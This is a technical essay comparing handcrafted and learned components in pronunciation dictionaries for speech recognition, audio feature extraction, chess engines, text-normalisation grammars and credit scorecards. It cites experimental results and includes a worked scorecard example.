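With the weaker architecture, the dictionary made almost no difference to American English. With the stronger one, the phoneme system made six more errors per thousand words. It actually substituted slightly fewer words (5.4 percent against 5.6), but deleted and inserted more. Sainath and colleagues thought the extra deletions probably came from the external dictionary and language model, whose influence had to be balanced against the network's. They ranked candidates by a score that was roughly

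log P(phonemes given audio) + λ × log P(words),

and found that results depended heavily on the weight λ, which worked best at about 0.1. If the network is overconfident about its phonemes, the second term has too little influence to correct it.

The phoneme system did better on some rare names. It correctly transcribed "Lindbergh" and "Ronkonkoma New York", which the spelling system wrote as "Concord New York". But the phoneme system's language model was also trained on a billion words of text that the spelling system was not given, so the dictionary may not fully explain the difference.

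On Indian English, the phoneme system made 316 errors per thousand words, against 184 for the system without a dictionary. The phoneme system used one dictionary and one set of phonemes for all five regional varieties. The experiment didn't include a dictionary written for Indian speakers, so the result doesn't show that every dictionary would have done so badly.

### Why the advantage moved

Sainath and colleagues suggest that a stronger network gains more from making all the decisions together. In the chain, the dictionary and language model receive only phonemes and their scores, so they can't use any other evidence in the audio about which word was meant. A spelling network can use the sound and the preceding words in the same decision. In one example, the spelling network wrote "Easy Metallica songs", while the phoneme system wrote "AZ Metallica songs".

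The chain also passes on mistakes in the dictionary. If the dictionary doesn't list a speaker's pronunciation of a word, the system may choose the wrong word even when it identifies every sound correctly. The multi-dialect phoneme system transcribed the name "Chris Moyles" as "Chris Miles", which the researchers classed as a pronunciation error. A spelling network instead learns from transcribed speech how different people say each word.

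But joint training can't be the whole explanation. In *From Senones to Chenones* (2019), Le, Zhang and colleagues at Facebook kept the hybrid chain and replaced only the dictionary's phonemes with letters. They let the model treat a letter differently depending on its neighbours and whether it stood at the edge of a word. On LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings with a "clean" test set and a harder "other" set, their largest phoneme model had word error rates of 3.6 and 8.3 percent. The letter model had rates of 3.2 and 7.6 percent, and was also better on rare words and proper nouns.

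Model size also mattered here. Among the smallest models, those using letters had a lower error rate than those using phonemes on the clean recordings (3.8 against 4.0) but a higher one on the harder recordings (9.6 against 9.3). Enlarging the network reduced errors by 16 to 21 percent with letters, but by only 10 to 11 percent with phonemes. A big enough network could learn the irregular relationship between English letters and sounds even when the rest of the chain remained.

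The amount of training data has a similar effect. Rossenbach and colleagues compared phonemes with short groups of letters in CTC systems that shared a word list and language model. With 250 hours of speech, phonemes gave a slightly lower error rate, 13.4 percent against 13.8, but with 2,500 hours they gave a higher one, 9.8 percent against 9.2. In this test, the network could learn from more recordings what the dictionary otherwise supplied.

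A list of valid words without pronunciations was useful for longer. Restricting the spelling-based CTC system to that list, without a language model, reduced its WER from 11.5 to 10.8 percent even after 2,500 hours. For a network that took its earlier output into account, WER fell only from 9.3 to 9.2 percent.

### From benchmarks to phones

By 2023, end-to-end systems held the best published results on the two most widely used English benchmarks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues collected these figures:

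| Benchmark | Best hybrid WER | Best end-to-end WER |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations, 300 hours of training speech) | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The end-to-end systems made 18 to 24 percent fewer errors. Because the complete systems came from different laboratories and used different networks and training methods, this comparison is weaker evidence about the dictionary itself than the controlled experiments are. In Arabic, Hussein and colleagues reached a word error rate of 12.5 percent on news broadcasts with a single end-to-end model. The previous best result, 13.2 percent, came from a combination of more than 30 modular systems.

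Google had another reason to drop the dictionary, since it wanted recognisers small enough to run on phones. He, Sainath and colleagues (2018) compared two such systems in *Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition for Mobile Devices*. A phoneme model with a 500,000-word dictionary had a word error rate of 9.3 percent on voice searches, while an end-to-end model of about the same size had a rate of 6.8 percent. Google put its first production model of this kind on the Pixel 4 phone in 2019.

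Google's servers still ran a chain of separate models, including a 764,000-word pronunciation model that took up 2.2 gigabytes and language models as large as 80 gigabytes. The end-to-end system that Sainath, He and colleagues (2020) described in *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model* took up 0.18 gigabytes in total. Its word error rate on voice searches was 6.1 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the server system.

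The 2020 system also needed a new way to handle accents, which the server chain had handled by listing several pronunciations of a word. Without accented training data, an early version had a WER of 24.7 percent on Indian English, slightly worse than the chain's 23.9. Adding recordings from eight other English-speaking countries reduced this to 17.8. The new data helped less elsewhere. The model equalled the chain in Kenya, at 27.2 percent, and was slightly worse in South Africa, at 14.8 against 14.3.

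### Supplying names without a dictionary

An end-to-end model can in principle spell any word, but it often gets rare names wrong, and engineers can't correct them by adding dictionary entries. Instead, they give the model a list of likely words, such as the user's contacts, when it runs. The 2018 phone system raised a candidate transcript's score when the transcript began to spell a listed name, and removed the increase if the rest of the name did not follow. A user with "Rhys" in their contacts would be more likely to get that spelling, without any change to the network.

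On real requests to call or text someone, the list reduced the end-to-end model's WER from 15.9 to 6.4 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for the older phoneme system, which also had a list. On synthetic requests to play songs, the list reduced the end-to-end model's WER from 20.0 to 3.4 percent, but the phoneme system did better, at 2.4 percent.

These lists are legible and easy to edit, but they normally give only the spelling, which causes trouble when a name is not pronounced as it is spelled. *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation* (2025) addresses this by bringing back a kind of pronunciation entry. It uses synthetic voices to say each rare word, then records how OpenAI's recogniser Whisper transcribes them. These transcriptions serve as alternative pronunciations, written in ordinary letters.

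Other systems accept phonemes alongside the listed words. Novitasari, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* that writing phonemes by hand takes advanced phonetic knowledge. They propose instead using familiar words that sound partly like the target, which an ordinary user could supply.

Word lists remain important with the newest models. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) tested two versions of Whisper with added parts for reading a word list, and three speech language models that take the list in a text prompt. On a set of YouTube recordings, the better Whisper version reduced the error rate on listed words from 48.1 to 5.7 percent. Adding 250 irrelevant words to the list raised the error rate only to 6.7 percent.

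Extra words in the list raised the language models' error rates more. With a short list, VibeVoice-ASR had the lowest error rate on the same recordings, 4.2 percent, but this rose to 27.9 percent with the 250 extra words. The language models also did better with words near the start of the prompt. The effect of an entry in such a list depends on what else is in the prompt, so adding one is a less predictable correction than adding a line to a dictionary.

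### Where dictionaries remain in use

End-to-end recognisers are now the default for many transcription tasks, but dictionaries have lasted longer where training speech is scarce. According to *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), HMM systems can need far less data and computing than end-to-end ones, and their separate language models can learn from written text. However, HMM systems also require considerable expertise, and many small languages lack the necessary dictionaries. *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025) adds that end-to-end training assumes a standard spelling, which some languages don't have. A hybrid system can record the sounds and the word separately.

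A dictionary also lets a system output words that never occurred in its training recordings. *Myovox* (2026) describes a system that reads speech from the muscles of the face, a task with little data. Its network predicts phonemes, and the system can produce any word in its dictionary and no others. The dictionary has 34,546 words, about five times the vocabulary of the recordings.

The best-established use is forced alignment, which finds where each word of a known transcript begins and ends in a recording. Linguists use it to measure speech, and engineers use it to cut up recordings for synthetic voices. The most widely used tool in research and industry is the Montreal Forced Aligner, which still combines a dictionary with an HMM and Gaussians. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool placed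 word starts within 20 milliseconds of human markings on average, on a standard set of English recordings. Three aligners based on neural recognisers were off by 43 to 110 milliseconds. The tool can also use neural recognisers to produce the transcript, since they are better at transcription.

CTC's blank symbol explains much of the difference. Training rewards the right letters in the right order, regardless of timing, so the network tends to output each letter in one or two slices and blanks in the rest. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, found that a typical word in one such model was 67 percent blank and that its first letter appeared about 33 milliseconds after the word had started. An HMM assigns every slice to a sound or to silence, which gives each word a definite start and end.

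By October 2026, the dictionary had lost this advantage too, at least in Zolkepli's tests. He trained a version of Whisper on 47 hours of speech in which people had marked or corrected the word boundaries. The model needed no dictionary, and its average error on the English recordings was 10.5 milliseconds, against 19.1 for the Montreal aligner. Its training data included other speakers from the same collections as the main test sets, which probably helped. But the model also avoids the work of building a dictionary and an acoustic model for each language, both of which the Montreal aligner needs and lacks for Malay and Indonesian.

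Many other neural aligners learn from boundaries that an HMM produced, so their training still depends on the older pipeline. Zolkepli avoided such data because a model trained on it can at best match the HMM.

### Finding and correcting errors

Rossenbach and colleagues still see a use for phoneme systems where someone wants to write custom pronunciations, since the loss of accuracy is small (0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on their larger training set). With a phoneme system, an engineer can trace a wrong word to the sounds, the dictionary entry or the word probabilities, and often correct it by editing one line. The Montreal aligner provides quality measures for each recording, which help users find faulty transcripts and dictionary entries.

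An end-to-end model has no pronunciation dictionary for engineers to inspect. They can measure its errors for Kenyan speakers, for example, but they can't look up which pronunciations it lacks. To reduce the errors, they usually collect more speech and retrain the model, or supply a list of words and test whether it helps.

But a dictionary does not make every fault easy to find. Rossenbach and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes began a transcript with "Matheus Aaron", a name that nobody had spoken. They traced the mistake to the training data, where 10 transcripts in the smaller set and 74 in the larger one began with that name. Models with a dictionary made the same mistake, because the acoustic network had learned it.

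## Designed parts that remain inside learned systems

End-to-end speech recognisers have no pronunciation dictionary, but most still use a handcrafted formula to prepare the sound for the network. Chess engines kept their handwritten search after networks replaced their handwritten evaluation, and many programs that read text aloud use grammars to pronounce numbers. How much a person can learn about the system from a designed part depends largely on whether that part supplies the network's input, calls the network repeatedly or restricts its output.

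### How a recogniser receives sound

Most recognisers start from log-mel features, which record how much energy a sound has in each band of frequencies at each moment. Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a typical recipe:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new window every 10 milliseconds.
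2. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits each window into its frequencies, and square the strength of each one.
3. Add up the results in 80 bands that follow the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch.
4. Take the logarithm of each total.

A common formula for the mel scale is

mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700),

where f is the frequency in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, but going from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where people hear small differences in pitch, and wide at high ones. The logarithm roughly imitates how people hear loudness, since doubling the energy in a band always adds the same amount. At 16,000 samples per second, a second of audio shrinks to about 8,000 numbers.

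Computing mel features discards information, including the exact timing of the waves within each window and fine detail at high frequencies. The features also work poorly when loudness changes a lot, as Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) note in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* A network that learned its own filters from the raw recording could in principle keep whatever the task requires.

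Vieting and colleagues tested this on Switchboard, training on 311 hours of telephone conversations. Their learned version applied 150 filters to the raw sound wave and combined the results in a second layer. Both layers started from random values and trained together with the rest of the recogniser. The table gives word error rates in percent on two sets of test conversations.

| Test set and training | Log-mel | Learned filters |
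|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, standard training | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Hub5'00, added regularisation | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Hub5'01, standard training | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Hub5'01, added regularisation | 11.2 | 11.3 |

With standard training, the learned filters overfitted, so the recogniser did much better on its training recordings than on new ones. To make overfitting harder, which is called regularisation, the researchers randomly sped up or slowed down the training recordings. This helped both versions, and the gap between them fell from 0.9 points to 0.1 on Hub5'01. That is a fairer test than Hub5'00, which the researchers used to choose their settings.

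The learned filters also needed a change to a standard training technique that hides random blocks of features. In log-mel features, neighbouring channels stand for neighbouring frequencies, so hiding a block removes a range of frequencies. Learned filters come in arbitrary order, and the network can spread information across them to compensate for the hidden ones. Vieting and colleagues instead applied a Fourier transform to the recording, hid a range of frequencies and converted the result back into sound. The handcrafted frequency analysis still helped to train the recogniser, although it was no longer part of the finished system.

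In a second experiment, log-mel features still did better than learned ones with more training data. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognition models on 960 hours of audiobooks in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*. Log-mel features gave error rates of 2.7 percent on the clean test set and 5.6 percent on the harder one, compared with 2.9 and 5.9 percent for the best learned design. The researchers had tuned the learned versions less, which may account for some of the gap.

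In the same experiment, many of the learned filters came to respond to a single band of frequencies, much like an older handcrafted filterbank modelled on the ear. The two approaches may perform so similarly because training largely rediscovered the existing design. Another learned method, LEAF, starts from handcrafted filters, and Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite two studies in which training barely changed them.

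### Recognisers without the formula

Log-mel features remain common in new systems. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe* describes a large recogniser from late 2026 that still computes them first. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) shows that Google's separate speech encoder for its Gemma 4 models also computes them first. The encoder is a network, trained on speech, that processes the features before a language model receives them.

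In *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, Fan, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) removed the learned encoder and gave their language model handcrafted log-mel features after only light processing. Its average word error rate on eight public test sets was 7.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for a similar system with an encoder trained from scratch and 5.6 percent for one with a pretrained encoder.

Google went further with Gemma 4 12B, released in June 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, the model has no audio encoder, and each 40-millisecond slice of the raw signal goes through only a linear projection (a set of weighted sums) before reaching the language model.

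In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to predict familiar properties of sound from the output of each layer. At the input, a probe could predict none of the variation in a voice's pitch, but after four layers it could predict 93 percent. Probes predicted loudness best after five layers, at 94 percent, and identified speech sounds best after eleven of the model's 48 layers. The early layers thus compute some of what a handcrafted formula would have supplied. The researchers note that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

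Using the raw signal has not yet improved transcription. Fan and colleagues ran Gemma 4 12B on their eight test sets, and its error rate averaged 26.8 percent. On the set of noisy meeting recordings, it often refused to answer or reported that it heard no speech. On the other seven sets, its error rate averaged 11.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for their own model. They had trained their model specifically on these kinds of speech but tested Gemma as released, so the difference can't be attributed to the raw signal alone. Still, Gemma's release shows that a general model can work without the formula.

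### Attacks and pawn pairs as inputs

The chess engine Stockfish brought back handcrafted inputs after dropping its handwritten evaluation. When its maintainers deleted the old rules in 2023, one of their complaints was that keeping the rules had not led to any new inputs for the network. In November 2025 they added "threat inputs". The developers' note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), defines each one as a pair of pieces in which the second stands on a square that the first attacks.

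For example, a white rook on a1 attacks a black rook on a8 only while the squares between them are empty. A pawn arriving on a4 turns off the input for that attack. None of the network's older king-and-piece inputs shows by itself whether the rook's path is clear, so the later layers had to infer it from the first layer's sums. Ordinary code can compute this exactly from the rules of chess.

On ARM processors, the kind found in phones and many laptops, the new version gained 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo over 73,728 games, equivalent to a score of about 52 percent. The full release, Stockfish 18, gained up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17, but it also included search improvements. The note credits earlier work on threat inputs in three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess. The idea seems to have come to Stockfish from those engines rather than from the handwritten rules its maintainers had kept for three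 years.

Stockfish 19 removed some redundant threat inputs and added features for pairs of pawns. Chess players have long judged pawns by their positions relative to each other. Two pawns side by side can protect each other as they advance, while the front pawn of two on the same file blocks the one behind it.

The old evaluation included terms for threats and pawn structure, and gave every pattern an explicit value. The new inputs only indicate that a pattern is present, and training determines how the network uses that information. Programmers still use their knowledge of chess to choose the network's inputs, which is a weaker form of the built-in knowledge that Sutton warned against. It is also less risky, because a wrong value can spoil an evaluation, whereas a network can learn to ignore a useless input.

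### The search around the network

The largest handwritten part of Stockfish is its search. It uses alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the result. Programmers have also added rules that skip branches that probably won't matter, but these rules can skip branches that do.

One such rule is the null move. The engine skips the turn of the player to move and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the engine stops searching there, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. This assumption fails in some endgames where every legal move worsens the player's position, so the code restricts the rule there. Under another rule, the engine searches the moves that look least promising to a smaller depth, and searches them more deeply only if the result is surprisingly good. People wrote the logic of these rules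 but set many of their numbers through automatic tuning and test games.

The search in Stockfish 18 also adjusts the network's evaluations according to patterns it finds, a method called correction history. If the network's evaluations have repeatedly been too high for positions with a certain pawn structure, for instance, the engine can lower the evaluation the next time that structure appears.

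Endgame tables, which users can download separately, are another designed part. They list whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw from every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. A program builds them by working backwards from checkmates and other known results to the positions that lead to them. This involves no judgement or training. When a search reaches a listed position, it can use the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

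In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without search. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, they trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish 16 rated the legal moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion training examples. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

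The network reached a rating of 2895, a grandmaster's level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. In a tournament among programs, it finished about 400 Elo behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores, even though Stockfish had only a twentieth of a second per move. Under the Elo formula, the network's expected score against that version is about 9 percent. The network also had trouble finishing won games because it could switch between plans when many moves looked completely winning, so the researchers used Stockfish to choose among its top moves in some of these positions.

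The network therefore learned from handwritten search and occasionally relied on it directly. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched the DeepMind network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation, using a design better suited to the geometry of the board. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, another DeepMind group, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), trained a language model on board games and found that adding search made it considerably stronger. The strongest engines still use search, although a network can learn much of what search finds.

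A chess network can still look ahead after the search code is removed. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single clear best line, a probe could read the network's own best move two turns later with 92 percent accuracy. Interfering with the related internal signals also made the network choose worse moves. Anyone can print the best line of moves found by Stockfish's search, but the researchers had to train a probe to recover part of the Leela network's line.

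### Turning "$2" into words

A program that reads text aloud must turn "$2" into "two dollars" before it can pronounce it. This step, text normalisation, has traditionally used handwritten grammars compiled into transducers like those in the old speech recognition chain. For "$2", the grammar matches a currency sign followed by a number, writes the number as a word, moves the currency after it and makes it plural. Other cases depend on context. "1/4" may be a date or a fraction, and in an American street address "123" is usually "one twenty three".

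In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016), Sproat and Jaitly tested whether neural networks could learn to convert written text to its spoken form. They needed examples of text paired with its spoken form, but people rarely write the spoken form out because English speakers already know how to read "6ft". So they ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia through Kestrel, Google's mostly handwritten system for this task, and trained networks on its output. From a sample of about 1,000 examples, they estimated that Kestrel's English output was wrong about 0.1 percent of the time.

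The first design was 99.3 percent accurate on English but read "60" as "six" and "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros". A second design reached 99.7 percent but read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters". These averages are inflated because about 93 percent of the test items were ordinary words or punctuation marks, which the system mostly had to leave unchanged.

Sproat and Jaitly attribute the wrong units to networks learning that words used in similar contexts are related, which is usually a strength. Pounds and euros, for example, both follow numbers. A near-synonym may be acceptable in translation, but substituting one currency for another is not. A listener who can't see the text may never notice the mistake. Researchers call an error unrecoverable if nobody could work out the original text from the spoken version.

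### Limiting what a network may say

Sproat and Jaitly also tried a compromise, now usually called a covering grammar. The grammar lists every reading that could be right, and the network chooses among them. For "2kg", it allows "two kilogram" and "two kilograms". Once the network has produced "two", the grammar gives "milligrams" an infinite penalty, while either form of "kilogram" receives a large bonus for completing a permitted reading.

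This takes much less work than a full grammar. The English version had about 150 lines, half of them language-independent rules for putting currency names after amounts, plus lists of about 450 money and measurement expressions. On 979 measurements, it raised accuracy from 97.9 to 99.1 percent, cutting errors from about 21 to 9. For "33 rpm", it corrected "thirty two revolutions per minute" to "thirty three revolutions per minute", and for "£5" it supplied the missing "pounds".

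The grammar did not prevent every error. When an expression such as "600 billion kWh" didn't match the grammar, the network worked alone. The grammar made no difference to accuracy on 471 amounts of money that had not occurred in training. In a few cases involving Indian rupees, the grammar matched but the system still gave a wrong number, such as reading "Rs.149" as "six". Sproat and Jaitly thought the network had probably not produced a correct reading for the grammar to select. A checker can enforce its rule only if the system has a fallback, such as a full grammar, for when every candidate fails.

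In Russian, the covering grammar lowered the accuracy score on measurements from 87.7 to 85.6 percent. But in 34 of the 50 cases scored as worse, the reference answer from Kestrel was wrong. In most of the others, a Wikipedia writer had made a grammatical mistake that Kestrel corrected and the covering grammar left as written.

### Language models against grammars

General language models later did much better on average. In *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023), Zhang, Bartley and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few dozen examples and compared its readings of 7,551 sentences with Kestrel's. People then checked the 540 cases where the two still differed after automatic corrections. They found 108 errors by GPT-4, about 40 percent fewer than Kestrel's 174. Neither count includes mistakes that both systems made in the same way.

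The ranking is different for unrecoverable errors, of which GPT-4 made nine and Kestrel one. GPT-4 read the first zero in "cd 004913" as a four, for example, while Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths". Most of Kestrel's other errors were awkward forms that a listener could still understand. GPT-4 also replaced the ordinary word "mooted" with "suggested", a kind of mistake that a grammar cannot make. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues argue that nine cases in 7,551 sentences is very few, and that adding some constraints on the output could remove them. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these counts don't show current error rates.

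Two papers from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about handwritten grammars. *Towards Efficient Simultaneous Inverse Text Normalization with Pretrained Text-to-Text Language Model* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) covers the reverse task in Vietnamese, turning a speech recogniser's "one point two dollars" back into "$1.20" while someone is still speaking. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the learned model had a word error rate of 0.64 percent, compared with 4.20 percent for a hybrid in which a network found the expressions and handwritten grammars converted them. The difference was smaller on the output of a real recogniser, which contained errors. There, the best version of the learned model had a rate of 10.7 percent and the hybrid 13.7 percent.

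But handwritten rules had produced the learned model's training data. The researchers used search patterns, conversion rules and a dictionary of about 125,000 foreign and unusual words to create five million pairs of written and spoken text. The test pairs came from the same process, which probably favoured a model trained on it. The finished system also kept one designed restriction. If its tagger marks a word as ordinary, the system copies that word straight to the output, so the part that writes new text cannot change it. Within the marked passages, the system could still misspell words, such as writing "Marid" for "Madrid".

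*Tha* (Yath, 2026) uses full handwritten grammars to convert Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, between written and spoken forms. Yath chose them on the grounds that neural models still occasionally misread numbers. The task is harder than in English because Khmer has no spaces between words, and short number words occur inside longer ones. The system rewrote 158 of 2,906 spoken-form sentences, and Yath judged 153 of the results correct. In one of the five errors, it turned 100 pounds of weight into £100. Yath did not compare the system with a neural one, so the paper doesn't show which is more accurate.

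The Vietnamese group could start from a news collection of about six billion words and a pretrained language model, while Khmer had no public set of correct answers, even for testing. The two groups also worried about different failures. Word error rate counts a misspelled name and a wrong price equally, but they are not equally bad for someone listening to a bank balance.

### Legible definitions and explained decisions

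A handcrafted part can be clearly defined and still reveal little about why a system made a particular decision. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) gives interpretability as one reason for using log-mel features. These features are interpretable in that a trained phonetician can recognise many vowels and consonants in a picture of them. But if a recogniser writes "Reese" for "Rhys", the picture shows only the sound that both names share, and the reason for the spelling lies in the network.

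Chess inputs have the same limitation. A player can confirm that one rook attacks another but can't tell from the network whether that attack raised or lowered the score, whereas the handwritten evaluation would have printed a number for threats.

Search provides more explanation, because a user can play a capture that Stockfish rejects and see the engine's reply. If the line ends in checkmate or the loss of a queen, the explanation is complete for practical purposes, since a person can judge the final position without the network. In a quiet position, the line may end with a small advantage that only the network has assessed. Nobody can check the whole search either, since Stockfish examines more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. Endgame tables provide less explanation. Their results are certain, but some of their wins take hundreds of moves that even grandmasters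 cannot explain.

Full text grammars come closest to explaining every decision. When Yath tested the Khmer system on number words from Google's older grammars, it got 228 of 265 whole numbers right. It read one spelling of "seventeen" as 15 followed by stray letters because the grammar lacked a spelling of "seven". After Yath added that spelling, all 265 were correct. A network might make a similar mistake, but the grammar's author could find the cause and predict the effect of the correction.

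A covering grammar limits the readings a network can choose from, so it explains only why the excluded readings can't occur. For example, it explains why "£900 million" can't be read as euros. The more readings the grammar allows, the more of the network's choice remains unexplained. For "2kg", the network chooses only between "kilogram" and "kilograms", so little is left to explain.

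## How a credit scorecard works and how much accuracy it gives up

Credit scorecards are only partly handcrafted. Their points come from data on past loans, but people choose the variables, group the answers and check the result. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), statistical credit scoring goes back to 1941, and logistic regression had become the industry standard by the 1990s.

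### From past loans to points

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans, of which 9,000 were repaid and 1,000 defaulted. An analyst first divides each variable into a few ranges, called bins. The table shows the bins for one variable, the share of their credit card limit that borrowers were using.

| Share of limit in use | Repaid | Defaulted | Share of all repayers | Share of all defaulters | Weight of evidence |
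|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 4,500 | 200 | 50% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,700 | 300 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 60% | 1,800 | 500 | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |

The last column measures how strongly each bin points towards repayment. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* defines it as

weight of evidence = ln(share of all repayers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin).

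A value of 0 means that the bin has the same mix of repayers and defaulters as the whole sample.

Software usually proposes the bins and an analyst corrects them. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a scorecard from FICO's data on 10,459 customers who had asked for credit secured on their homes. Their algorithm chose splits that raised a variable's information value, which is the sum over its bins of

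(share of repayers − share of defaulters) × weight of evidence.

For card use in the invented example, this total is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0 + (−0.3) × (−0.92), or 0.55. The algorithm stopped when another split would have raised the total by less than 5 percent. The researchers then merged some bins by hand. For example, FICO's rules for the data required the default rate to fall steadily as the time since a customer's last late payment increased, but it did not, so they combined two neighbouring bins.

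The next step is logistic regression. It replaces each answer with its weight of evidence and finds the multipliers that best fit the past outcomes. Suppose the lender also uses the borrower's last missed payment and the age of their oldest account, and the regression gives

ln(odds) = 2.2 + 0.8 × card use + 0.7 × missed payment + 0.5 × account age.

The odds are the number of repayers for each defaulter, which is 9 to 1 in the whole sample, and ln 9 is about 2.2. If the three variables were independent among repayers and among defaulters, every multiplier would be 1. The multipliers are smaller because borrowers close to their card limit also tend to miss payments, and the regression avoids counting the same evidence twice.

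Lenders convert the result into a more convenient scale with

score = offset + factor × ln(odds).

A common choice is that 20 extra points double the odds and that 600 points mean odds of 30 to 1. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.693, to their logarithm, so the factor is 20 / 0.693 = 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. Every borrower starts with 501.9 + 28.85 × 2.2, which is 565 points. Each answer adds 28.85 × its multiplier × its weight of evidence, so using over 60 percent of the limit adds 28.85 × 0.8 × (−0.92), or −21. The finished scorecard looks like this:

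| Variable | Answer | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | 565 |
| Share of card limit in use | Under 30% | 0.92 | +21 |
| | 30% to 60% | 0 | 0 |
| | Over 60% | −0.92 | −21 |
| Last missed payment | Never | 0.59 | +12 |
| | Over a year ago | −0.33 | −7 |
| | Within the past year | −1.25 | −25 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years | 0.51 | +7 |
| | 3 to 10 years | −0.13 | −2 |
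| | Under 3 years | −0.69 | −10 |

### Scoring one applicant

An applicant uses 75 percent of her card limit, missed a payment eight months ago and opened her oldest account 12 years ago. Her score is 565 − 21 − 25 + 7 = 526. That corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1 that she will repay, or a 30 percent chance of default. A lender that accepts only scores of 560 or more would refuse her.

The table also shows why she was refused, which the law often requires lenders to explain. Compared with the best possible answers, she lost 42 points for card use, 37 for the missed payment and none for account age. She can also work out that bringing her card use below 30 percent would raise her score to 568, which is enough to pass.

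Even with a scorecard, the order of the reasons depends on whether an applicant's points are compared with the maximum or the average. Bücker and colleagues use the average in the training data. In this example, the average borrower has about 5 points for card use and 4 for missed payments, so the applicant is 26 points short on card use and 29 short on missed payments. The missed payment becomes the main reason, though the score stays the same.

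Bins also make scores jump at their edges. A borrower who goes from 59 to 61 percent of the limit loses 21 points, enough to halve the odds of repayment. Bins with few customers can produce odd results too. In Bücker and colleagues' 16-variable scorecard, customers who carry a balance on 12 or 13 cards or similar accounts lose 25 points, while those who carry one on 14 or more lose only 9. Each of these bins holds about 1 percent of customers, so the difference may well be due to chance. An advantage of the scorecard is that a reader can find such quirks by looking down a column.

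### Forty years of credit data against newer models

In the best-known comparison of scoring methods, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 of them on eight retail credit datasets in 2015. Ensembles, which combine many models, performed best, according to Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025). *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* puts the ensembles' gain at 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5.

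Lessmann also took part in a later comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 methods on 14 datasets. The methods included boosted trees, which build hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost and CatBoost are two widely used versions. The strongest method was TabPFN-3, a network trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. It takes a lender's past loans and their outcomes as input and predicts the outcomes of new loans without further training. The last column shows each other method's gain over guessing as a share of TabPFN-3's gain.

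| Method | Average AUC | Share of the best gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 81% |
| XGBoost | 0.725 | 85% |
| T2G-Former, the best conventional neural network | 0.749 | 94% |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 94% |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 100% |

The interpretability tax in this comparison is 0.049, near the top of the older range. The choice of opaque model also matters a lot, since XGBoost's performance is closer to logistic regression's than to CatBoost's. But the logistic regression used raw variables instead of a scorecard's weight-of-evidence bins, so each numeric variable could have only a straight-line effect on the log-odds. A carefully binned scorecard would probably have done better, so its interpretability tax is likely smaller than 0.049.

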